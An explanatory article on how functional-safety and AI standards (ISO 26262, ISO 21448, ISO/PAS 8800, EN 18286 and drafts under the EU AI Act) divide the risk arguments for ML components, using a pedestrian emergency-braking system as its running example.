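# AI safety standards for safety-critical systems, and which standard covers which risk argument

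## Standards, the bodies that write them, and what it means to own a risk argument

A safety-critical system is one that can injure or kill people when it goes wrong, such as a car's brakes, an aircraft's flight controls, an infusion pump or a factory robot arm. Their makers work to safety standards, which are published documents on how to design, test and document a product so that its risks stay acceptably low. The older standards assume that engineers specify a machine's behaviour in advance. Many products now contain machine learning (ML) components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and committees in several industries have been writing new documents for them.

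The new standards did not replace the old ones. A car with a neural network falls under several standards at once, and each covers only some of the reasons the car could hurt someone. Anyone who has to show that the car is safe must first work out which standard covers which reason.

Automatic emergency braking, in which the car brakes without waiting for the driver, is a good example because its function is simple but it can fail in complicated ways. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system built in a driving simulator and published with its code and the safety argument for its ML component. A radar tracks whatever is ahead of the car. When the radar data indicate a collision in less than four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which determines whether the object is a pedestrian. A second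 trained model checks that the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

### Hazards, risks and arguments

Safety engineers use some everyday words in fixed senses. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which engineers usually cite as TR 5469, takes its definitions from IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A safe product therefore still carries some risk, and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable.

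Borg and colleagues found two hazards in SMIRK. The system might miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it might brake hard for no reason, which they call ghost braking. They rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but noted that the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. Their top safety requirement therefore covers both hazards by requiring the car to brake "if and only if" it is about to hit a pedestrian.

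One hazard can have many causes. A car might miss a pedestrian because the camera has failed, because a programmer made a mistake, because low sun has washed out the image, because the training data contained too few children, or because somebody has tampered with the system. Each cause requires different evidence of safety. Tests on thousands of images, for example, don't show that the camera is unlikely to fail. The discussion below is therefore organized around risk arguments. A risk argument is a reasoned claim, backed by evidence, that the risk from one kind of cause is acceptably low.

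For SMIRK, an argument about detection errors in a system with no fault can fit in three lines:

- Claim: under the stated driving conditions, the risk that the car fails to brake because the network missed a pedestrian is acceptably low.
- Reasoning: the network processes ten images a second and the radar gives up to four seconds' warning, so one missed image costs a tenth of a second. The car fails to brake in time only if the misses persist.
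- Evidence: on test images that played no part in training, the network misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in one image at most.

The figures in the evidence line are targets that Borg and colleagues set for the network, and the wording of the argument is simplified from theirs. If misses fell at random, a network that missed 7% of pedestrians per image would miss two or more times in about 4% of five-image sequences, which is four times what the sequence target allows. A network that only just met the per-image target would therefore probably fail the sequence target. Misses are also unlikely to fall at random. A pedestrian whose coat blends into the hedge in one image will probably blend into it in the next, and the reasoning line holds only if such runs of misses are ruled out.

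The "stated driving conditions" matter just as much. SMIRK's are close to ideal: a rural single-lane road, clear daylight with the sun overhead, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h. The argument therefore can't be applied to a real car at dusk.

A safety case, which some standards call an assurance case, is the structured argument and evidence that a whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It joins many risk arguments and gets big quickly. For SMIRK's ML component alone, in those conditions, the team needed 34 separate pieces of evidence and documentation.

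### How much force a document has

Two organisations publish most of the documents in this field: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, and their technical committees write the texts. The letters in front of a document's number show how much agreement stood behind it. The 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for the committees, sets these conditions:

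| Document | Vote needed to publish | May it contain requirements? | Lifespan | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Yes | No fixed limit, with regular reviews | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 |
| Technical Specification (TS) | Two-thirds of participating members that vote | Yes | No fixed limit, with regular reviews | ISO/TS 5083 |
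| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | Simple majority of participating members that vote | Yes | Six years at most, then conversion or withdrawal | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Technical Report (TR) | Simple majority of participating members that vote | No | No fixed limit, with regular reviews | ISO/IEC TR 5469 |

A committee publishes a Technical Specification when the subject is still developing or when it cannot yet agree on a full standard. It publishes a Publicly Available Specification to meet an urgent market need. Neither may conflict with an International Standard, but the rules allow competing Technical Specifications and competing Publicly Available Specifications. In the braking example, the relevant document is ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a type that needs only a simple majority and expires after six years.

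A document's type does not always show whether it contains requirements. In ISO and IEC texts, a requirement uses the word "shall", and a company that skips it cannot claim to conform. Guidance uses "should" or just explains. A Technical Report is not allowed to contain requirements or recommendations; ISO says these reports exist to inform. An International Standard, though, can consist entirely of guidance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements that auditors can certify an organisation against, with ISO/IEC 42005, a standard from the same committee that offers guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems.

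The first sentence of a document's scope clause usually shows whether it sets requirements, gives guidance or only describes. TR 5469 "describes" the use of AI in safety functions. ISO and IEC have been turning it into a three-part Technical Specification, TS 22440. Part 1 "provides requirements", according to the project entry in *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 "provides guidance" on nearly the same topics, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains worked examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. An engineer's claim to follow TS 22440 is therefore unclear unless it names the part.

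National standards are often the same texts under another number. For example, DIN plans to issue Part 1 as DIN ISO IEC/TS 22440-1. ISO notes that European standards, which have the prefix EN, are mandatory for members of the European standards body CEN. These members are national standards bodies, which must adopt the text, but manufacturers do not have to follow it.

Every document described so far is voluntary by default. Unlike a regulation, which binds companies directly, a standard binds a company only when a law, a regulator or a contract makes it binding. In the EU, following certain standards also brings a legal presumption of conformity.

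The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (UNECE WP.29), a working party of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, is a regulator, not a standards body. Its voting members are governments, and they adopt UN Regulations, which the countries that apply them use to approve new vehicle types. An approval authority can refuse a car that fails UN Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in passenger cars and vans, but it cannot refuse one just because the carmaker ignored ISO 21448, unless a regulation gives that standard legal effect.

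### Who writes what

Six groups account for most of the documents that matter here.

- ISO/TC 22/SC 32, a subcommittee on the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, writes the core safety standards for cars. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, list separate working groups in it for functional safety, cybersecurity, software updates, driving automation and AI.
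- IEC SC 65A writes IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which the automotive ISO 26262 descends.
- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 writes general standards on AI for every industry. ISO also gives it the job of advising other committees that work on AI applications.
- CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) counted 25 activities under way there and 15 published standards, some of which JTC 21 took over from ISO and IEC.
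- SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114, an American and a European aviation group working together, write guidance for certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists their main document, ED-324, as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.
- UL Standards & Engagement, an American non-profit organisation, writes UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products such as driverless cars.

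The groups do talk to each other. SC 42 has formal links to the road-vehicle subcommittee, the machinery committee, SC 65A and EUROCAE, and it wrote TR 5469 together with experts from SC 65A. The reason for that collaboration was a gap. André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, writing in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* before the report came out, found that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI, and that its revision at the time was not going to add any. (KAN is a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation.)

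In a November 2024 survey, Ullrich and colleagues counted 102 standards in preparation on AI safety for automated driving. About 25% came from SC 42, 17% from the ISO committee on intelligent transport systems and 10% from the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on software engineering. The road-vehicle subcommittee had only seven, although a car's safety argument relies mostly on its documents.

The number is rough because the drafts were not public and the survey had to rely largely on titles. The survey also defined its scope broadly, and one entry is a framework for visualising data quality. Its list of committees covers ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE but omits SAE, UL, EUROCAE and JTC 21.

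No later count repeats that exercise, and the newer figures measure other things. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, runs a database of AI standards on every subject, both published and in preparation. It held more than 700 entries in July 2025 (Price 2025, *Research Tools*) and more than 870 by June 2026 (ITU, *AI Standards Exchange Database*). Judging by the contributors ITU names, it too leaves out SAE, UL and EUROCAE. BSI's *ART/1*, the page of the British committee that follows SC 42 and JTC 21, listed 110 projects in progress around the same time, including some purely national work. SC 42 alone had 6 published standards in December 2020 (ISO) and 45 by April 2026 (iTeh, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*). Most of these documents have little to do with safety-critical functions such as braking, but someone has to open them to find that out.

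### What it means to own a risk argument

"Owner" is not an official term in standardisation. It is a convenient label for the document that an engineer should follow when arguing about a particular cause of harm, and three questions identify it:

1. Does the document's scope clause include the cause?
2. Does the document set requirements for it?
3. Do related documents refer to it for that cause?

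The scope clause does the most to narrow down which standard applies. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, including foreseeable misuse but explicitly excluding deliberate attacks. Borg and colleagues followed ISO 21448, so they left attacks out of their safety argument and gave security a low priority in the design. That is reasonable for a research demonstrator, but a carmaker that did the same without looking for the document that covers attacks would put a car on the road with a safety case that doesn't address them.

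Some documents appear to own a risk argument but contain no requirements, which rules them out. The scope clause of TR 5469 fits the braking network well because it covers AI inside a safety function. Steimers and Bömer also reported plans to build later documents on it. But a Technical Report cannot contain requirements, so a company that claims to comply with TR 5469 has not committed to anything an assessor could check.

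When the scopes of two standards overlap, their cross-references often show how the standards fit together. ISO and IEC documents list their normative references in clause 2, right after the scope. These are outside texts whose content counts as part of the document's own requirements, so they carry far more weight than bibliography entries. Scope clauses can also refer to other standards. According to DIN, Part 1 of TS 22440 is for use with the applicable functional safety standards, so it supplements IEC 61508 and related standards rather than replacing them. Engineers can often check all this without buying the documents, because the free samples from standards shops tend to include the opening clauses.

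No authority decides which standard owns which risk argument. Within ISO and IEC, the closest thing to a check for overlap is the review of new project proposals. The ISO/IEC Directives require the proposing committee's leadership, or the central office, to assess how a proposal relates to existing work, which should take no more than two weeks. Nobody performs this check across ISO, SAE, UL and EUROCAE together, so standards can overlap. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, for example, describes three documents on the cybersecurity of AI (ISO/IEC 27090, prEN 304 223 and prEN 18282) that overlap in subject but come from different committees and differ in legal force and timetable. Readers have to infer the division of labour from scope clauses and cross-references, and careful readers can disagree about it.

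Owning an argument is also different from being accountable for it. ISO 21448 owns the argument about low sun in the sense that it sets out what a company must show, but ISO does not inspect the car, approve the test results or compensate the injured pedestrian. Borg and colleagues note that the standard sets high-level requirements for the safety case and that the organisation developing the system has to work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is enough. They did this with AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety arguments about ML components. A carmaker could use AMLAS or another method, or buy the camera and its network from a supplier along with part of the evidence, but it would still be the named applicant for approval.

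## Find which laws apply and which standards count towards compliance

A company applying for approval has to satisfy a product law, the legislation under which an authority can allow a product onto the market or keep it off. That law determines which standards will help, so the first step is to find it. The next step is to look up which standards it recognises, and for which of its requirements. A company that starts instead with a standard that has "artificial intelligence" in its title can spend a year earning a certificate that has no legal effect on its product.

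Laws recognise standards in different ways. EU vehicle law makes UN Regulations compulsory, so the braking system must pass the tests in UN Regulation No. 152. EU laws on medical devices and machinery state broad requirements and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also relies on harmonised standards.

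### How a standard gains legal effect

What makes a harmonised standard attractive is the presumption of conformity. If a company follows the standard, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the product has to show that it breaks the law. A standard gets there in five steps:

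1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements to cover. For the AI Act it asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, datasets, human oversight and cybersecurity. It made the first version of this request in 2023, before the Act was final, and later revised it.
2. A technical committee writes the draft. For the AI Act this is JTC 21. Commission officials attend its meetings but don't write the text. The Commission also pays outside consultants to assess draft harmonised standards, as CEN's *The Annex Z* (2024) explains.
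3. National standards bodies comment on the draft in a public enquiry, the committee revises it, and CEN and CENELEC publish it. At this point it is a European Standard with an EN number, and it gives no presumption of anything.
4. The Commission compares the published text with the law.
5. If the text passes, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

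The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard or its parts "actually" cover, according to *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST*, a list of the Commission's checks hosted by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. An annex at the back of the standard, usually called Annex ZA, matches each legal requirement to the clauses that address it. A requirement missing from the annex gets no presumption, even if the standard covers the subject at length. The presumption lasts only as long as the standard's citation stays in the Official Journal.

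An EN number alone is therefore weak evidence that a standard counts towards compliance. ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks, became a European Standard in February 2024 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*, 2024), but it stopped at the third step. A company that follows all of it must still demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by other means.

### Direct duties and duties through sector law

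The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, and that product falls under a law listed in the Act's Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment (a check by someone other than the manufacturer).

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) rewrote the Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. An AI system used only for convenience or to improve performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

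The pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system clearly qualifies, because its purpose is to prevent harm. A robot's path planner, sold to save time, is harder to classify. If the planner misjudges the scene and swings the arm into a worker when nothing is broken, functional safety doesn't treat that as a malfunction, because the planner behaved as designed. It may well count as a "failure" under the Act, but the amended definition isn't explicit, and a manufacturer could dispute this.

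For high-risk systems in products, everything then depends on which half of Annex I lists the product law.

- **Section A** brings direct duties. The manufacturer has to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9 to 15), along with duties such as running a quality management system (Article 17). The assessor checks the requirements as part of the product's normal conformity assessment.
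- **Section B** brings almost no direct duties. Apart from the classification rule and some provisions on testing, the Act works by changing other laws. When the Commission writes new technical rules under those laws, it has to take the Act's requirements in Articles 8 to 15 into account.

The amendment postponed the high-risk duties because the standards were late. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification and hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

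It also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, because applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together might create overlaps. Any summary from before July 2026 that puts machinery under the direct duties is now out of date. Summaries that put cars there were always wrong, because the two main EU laws on car safety, Regulations (EU) 2018/858 and 2019/2144, are in Section B. The AI Act's full title also names both among the laws it amends. Readers can check the machinery change in the codes that the amendment gives Section A laws for assessors to use. The codes start at 0102, and 0101 would have been machinery.

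### Four products

| Product | Main product law | Place in Annex I | How the AI Act's requirements reach it | Use of the Act's harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger car with emergency braking | Regulations (EU) 2018/858 and 2019/2144 | Section B | Through future vehicle rules | No presumption for the car |
| Industrial robot | Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Section B, formerly A | Through additions to the Machinery Regulation, due to apply by 2 August 2028 | Temporary presumption until machinery has its own AI standards |
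| Medical imaging device | Medical Devices Regulation (EU) 2017/745 | Section A | Directly, from 2 August 2028 | Presumption for the requirements each standard covers |
| Drone | Civil Aviation Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 | Section B | Through future aviation rules | No presumption for the drone |

The car's braking network can fit the AI Act's definition of high-risk, but the Act doesn't require the carmaker to run a risk management system for it or to meet the Act's data requirements. Approval depends on vehicle law instead. Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has had to "take into account" the AI Act when it writes new vehicle rules, but that wording leaves it a lot of freedom, and approvals won't change until such rules exist. So for most causes of harm in the braking example, the standards that apply in practice are ones the AI Act doesn't mention.

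For the robot, the protection is meant to move from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, reflecting the AI Act's Articles 8 to 15 and its duties on quality management, record keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for these requirements, a robot maker can use the AI Act's standards to gain a presumption of conformity under machinery law. Work that manufacturers did to prepare for Section A therefore still counts, but they can't yet know the exact wording they will have to meet.

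The imaging device is the only one of the four with direct duties under the AI Act. For example, if a scanner's software flags suspected strokes, a notified body checks the Act's requirements together with the medical ones. Notified bodies are independent organisations that a national authority has designated to assess such products. A body designated only under medical law can do this if its existing designation shows that it meets certain conditions in the Act, but it must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

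Two provisions could reduce the duties of the scanner's manufacturer. By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to specify where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and can then limit the Act's duties there. Also, if the first unit of a model is lawfully on sale before 2 August 2028, the manufacturer can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. The amendment does not settle whether retraining the scanner's neural network counts as such a change.

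Drones show why a product's legal category matters more than its technology. Annex I lists the Civil Aviation Regulation in Section B, only as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft and their equipment. But a small drone sold as a toy is also a toy under EU law, and toys are in Section A. Drones also contain radio equipment, which has its own Section A law. Under the amendment, a product no longer becomes high-risk if it needs third-party assessment solely for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio spectrum interference.

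### EN 18286, the first standard to complete the process

EN 18286:2026 covers quality management systems, the procedures and responsibilities through which a company controls its work. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

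EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires anyone who places a high-risk AI system on the market to have a quality management system with 13 elements. These include a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for design and testing, data management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and communication with authorities. Article 17 becomes binding along with the other high-risk duties in December 2027 or August 2028, so a manufacturer that adopts EN 18286 today is preparing in advance.

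CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, defines "quality" as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. In ordinary quality management, quality includes meeting customers' expectations, but a scanner could meet those expectations and still fail the draft's definition.

Annex ZA of that draft is short. It claims to cover Article 17(1), the monitoring duty in Article 72 and one sentence of Article 11, the sentence that requires technical documentation to exist and stay up to date. It marks Article 17(2), on adapting the system to the size of the company, as "Not covered". It covers the risk management element of Article 17 only if the company also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9. And it has no entries at all for these requirements:

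- Article 9 on risk management
- Article 10 on training, validation and test data
- Articles 12 to 14 on logging, transparency and human oversight
- Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

These are most of the requirements that concern the AI system itself. The scanner's manufacturer could use EN 18286 to show that it has a procedure for checking training data, but the standard gives no presumption that the data behind the stroke detector are good enough for Article 10. Clause numbers changed after the October 2025 draft, so anyone relying on the standard should use the annex in the published edition.

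Authorities will probably accept that the presumption in Article 40 of the AI Act covers Article 17, although the 2026 amendment does not state this explicitly. The presumption concerns the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, according to the European Commission's revised request for standards, and Article 17 is in the next section of the Act. But the amendment added a sentence to Article 40 that refers to a presumption for both sections, and the Commission has now cited a standard written specifically for Article 17.

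### Why ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001 were not enough

Two well-known standards for management systems already existed. ISO 9001 covers quality management in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation governs its development and use of AI. Auditors certify companies against both. In *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (2026), Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, who work on AI certification at BSI, compared them with six things that Article 17 demands:

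| What Article 17 demands | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Generic rules for making products | Requirements on processes, with controls the company can select |
| Data management procedures | Nothing | Controls the company can select |
| Monitoring of each system after sale | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
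| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing | Nothing |

BSI sells certification and training in this area, so it has an interest in finding gaps that a new standard can fill, but other evidence supports its comparison. The Commission separately concluded that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system in the AI Act, which is why it asked for a new standard. The draft of EN 18286 also has tables matching its clauses to those of the older standards. Neither older standard has a counterpart for the clause on compliance strategy or the clause on operation and control, which includes monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

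Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 as high for leadership, planning, staff competence, documentation and internal review. A company with ISO/IEC 42001 in place already has much of the organisational part of EN 18286, and would mainly have to add controls for each AI system. The EN 18286 draft does not require a separate quality management system, so a medical manufacturer can build the new requirements into the one it already runs under ISO 13485, the usual quality standard for medical devices.

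American companies often start from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary, and NIST sets no pass mark and issues no certificate for it. It is a sensible way to organise a risk programme but, like ISO/IEC 23894, it gives no presumption of conformity in the EU.

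### What a management-system certificate can support

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to an organisation. The auditor reviews policies, responsibilities and records to check that the company follows its own procedures. The standard sets no limit on how many pedestrians a network may miss. A supplier could set a target of 30% missed pedestrians, test against it, document the result and, in principle, keep its certificate, even though the car would be dangerous.

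EN 18286 is more product-specific because it requires evidence for each AI system in its scope, but Naderi and colleagues state that it is neither a procedure for assessing a product's conformity nor a risk management system. Under the AI Act's procedure for notified bodies, the notified body examines the technical documentation as well as deciding whether to approve the quality management system. It must also run tests itself if the manufacturer's tests don't satisfy it.

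The certificates are still useful in a safety case. SMIRK's miss rate, for example, would mean little if the developers had let test images leak into the training set, which is easy to do by accident when several teams share data. A well-run management system, with controlled datasets and recorded changes, is a good reason to believe that the test and training images were kept apart. The certificate can therefore support the claim that the test was sound, but the test is still needed to show that the network detects pedestrians well enough.

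A carmaker should be particularly careful with a supplier's EN 18286 certificate, because its value depends on which requirements the supplier declared. Naderi and colleagues reviewed each clause of the standard for companies whose AI is not high-risk. They judged that about 47% of it could be assessed normally and 37% needed reinterpretation. The remaining 16%, the regulatory core, lost its content because these companies had no such duties to fulfil. They warned that unless a company clearly declares which requirements it set itself, the certified "quality" is close to meaningless. A similar problem arises with a braking network, because Section B removes most of the duties that would give "quality" its meaning.

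### The standards still in draft

Separate standards are being developed for the requirements that EN 18286 does not cover, but the Commission had not cited any of them in the Official Journal when it cited EN 18286.

prEN 18228 covers risk management under Article 9; the "pr" prefix marks it as a draft. CEN and CENELEC submitted it to enquiry on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists its publication date as 30 March 2027. The German comment period ran until 11 November 2026 (DIN, 2026), so the committee still has comments to resolve. The original proposal, which BSI circulated, was to compare ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 with Article 9 and write whatever was missing.

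Datasets come under prEN 18284, which supports Article 10 and was still a draft in July 2026. It builds on a separate draft, prEN 18283, for the parts of Article 10 on bias, so a company will need both.

The EN 18229 series is harder to follow because the committee has rearranged it. In October 2025 it had two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. In CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, which went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, Part 1 covers only logging. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from an EU-funded project that supports standards experts, lists Part 2 as transparency. DIN (2026) lists Part 3 as human oversight, with a German comment period that ended on 7 October 2026. Accuracy and robustness, the subjects closest to a network's miss rate, have presumably moved to a later part, though Naderi and colleagues still showed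 them as Part 2 in July 2026.

The reshuffle has already made one cross-reference out of date. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, makes Part 1 of EN 18229 a normative reference but cites it under its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight". If nobody corrects this before publication, the reference will point to a document that covers only logging. Cybersecurity has a separate draft, prEN 18282.

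### Harm without injury

Product safety standards deal with physical harm, which in TR 5469 includes damage to property and the environment. In prEN 18228, harm means injury or damage to a person's health, or interference with fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can lead to one of these harms. A hazard list written for one standard will therefore be incomplete for the other.

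An action can interfere with a right without causing anyone a loss. The draft gives the example of someone who reads another person's private information without consent. This interferes with the right to privacy even if it has no further consequences, and covert surveillance can do so even if the person never finds out. Safety engineers are used to working backwards from an accident, but in these cases there may not be one.

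The usual way of calculating risk also fits fundamental rights badly. The draft still defines risk by probability and severity, and it requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk without specifying the levels. But it also recognises absolute rights, which nobody may limit under any circumstances. An engineer can defend one missed pedestrian in so many million kilometres, but it is much less clear what rate of interference with an absolute right would be acceptable. The draft has an annex on how to set criteria for fundamental rights because the usual methods don't provide an answer.

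Sometimes one defect raises concerns about both safety and discrimination. Suppose that 5% of the pedestrians in SMIRK's test images were children, and that the network missed 14% of the children but only 6.5% of the adults. The overall miss rate would be just under 6.9%, within the 7% target. But the children would be in greater physical danger, which a good safety analysis should find by breaking the results down by group. The difference might also amount to age discrimination, which a company would have to consider even if no child was hurt.

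prEN 18228 offers a general process for physical harm, but the standards for each industry go into far more detail. No other product-safety standard covers fundamental rights in comparable depth, so once prEN 18228 is published, it will be the natural choice for arguing that those rights are protected wherever the AI Act applies directly, as it does to the scanner. The car has no equivalent standard, because the Act's duties will apply to it only through future vehicle rules. For the robot, the Commission has to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but the law describes what it must add to the Machinery Regulation as "health and safety requirements", and it is unclear how much protection of other rights that term will cover.

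## Sort each hazard by its cause

Once a company knows which laws and standards apply, it has to divide the safety work among them. The car industry divides it by cause rather than by harm, because the cause determines which countermeasures work. Unwanted braking and missed pedestrians can both come from a broken chip, low sun, a poor training set or an attacker. A second chip that checks the first one can catch a hardware fault, but it does nothing about low sun or a poor training set.

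ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) deals with functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in the specification or performance of a system that has no fault. Its introduction acknowledges that engineers could treat these as systematic faults, the development errors that ISO 26262 already covers, but keeps them separate because they need different measures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses faults that make a system deviate from it. That assumption suits a brake light, which is safe as long as it works as designed, but not a pedestrian detector, which can work as designed and still miss someone.

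*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects to splitting hazards between standards because companies have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent. ISO 26262 also requires engineers to validate a safety concept, the plan for keeping faults from causing harm, but the researchers could not determine how to do this with the standard's own measures when sensor readings are noisy. Even a working camera produces noise, so the problem affects emergency braking too. Merging the standards would reduce some paperwork, but engineers would still need separate evidence about broken chips and low sun.

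One analysis can cover separate causes, though. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) examines an emergency braking system for aircraft, in which a learned model has to recognise a sign in camera images. The paper uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back to the events that can produce it. The tree includes the model's insufficient performance as a separate event from random hardware failures. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the camera works, no data get corrupted on the way and nothing else in view resembles the sign. A carmaker can't assume any of this, so its tree would need more branches.

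### The braking system and its two hazards

From here on, the example is a simplified production car. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, and a neural network finds pedestrians in the images and estimates how far away they are. The braking logic, which is ordinary hand-written software, applies the brakes if it calculates that the car is about to hit one of them. Unlike SMIRK, this car has no radar, so it relies on the camera alone. ISO 21448 clearly applies because its scope clause explicitly includes emergency intervention systems.

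The hazards are the same as SMIRK's: the car may brake without need, or it may fail to brake for a pedestrian.

The car also has an attentive driver, who steers, watches the road and can brake if the system doesn't. ISO 26262 rates hazards partly by controllability, the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the ratings assume an attentive driver, so they can't apply directly to a driverless car.

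### Five questions

For each possible cause of either hazard, an engineer can ask these questions in order:

1. Did something depart from its design? Broken chips, loose connectors and programming errors all count. They are malfunctions, which ISO 26262 covers.
2. Was the design or its performance inadequate? If every part worked as specified and the car was still dangerous, the cause belongs to ISO 21448.
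3. Does the inadequacy lie in learned behaviour? If so, ISO/PAS 8800 also applies.
4. Did someone attack the system, or misuse it in a way the carmaker could reasonably have foreseen? Attacks belong to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Foreseeable misuse belongs to ISO 21448.
5. Does the cause lie outside the vehicle? Weather and other road users mostly stay with ISO 21448, but radio interference and messages from roadside equipment bring in further standards.

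The specification separates the first two questions. Suppose the braking logic should act when a collision is 1.5 seconds away. If a programmer types 0.5 by mistake, the code departs from its specification, and the error falls under ISO 26262. If the specification gives 0.5 because its author forgot about wet roads, the code matches it, and the error is an "insufficiency of specification" under ISO 21448. The two cars would behave identically, so a crash investigator would have to read the specification to know which error occurred.

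The other kind of functional insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera's range or a network's accuracy. ISO 26262 doesn't cover this kind, because the scope clause of Part 9 excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when it has no faults (ISO, 2018). Such a limit causes harm only when something in the world exposes it, which ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition. In ISO's example, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstances that lead to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy.

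Each entry in the hazard list should name both the condition and the failure it causes in the network. "Low sun" is incomplete, because low sun is harmless if the network still detects pedestrians. "Low sun washes out the image and the network misses a pedestrian" gives the engineer something to test and fix.

The third question has a less settled answer. In 2022, ISO 21448 listed insufficiencies of AI algorithms as its own subject, but ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, did not exist until December 2024. ISO/PAS 8800 devotes a clause to data, including how to analyse a dataset for safety problems, and ISO 21448 has no comparable clause. ISO/PAS 8800 is therefore the better standard for causes in the training data, while ISO 21448 still covers their effect on the whole car. A reader who relies on the 2022 list alone would assign both to ISO 21448.

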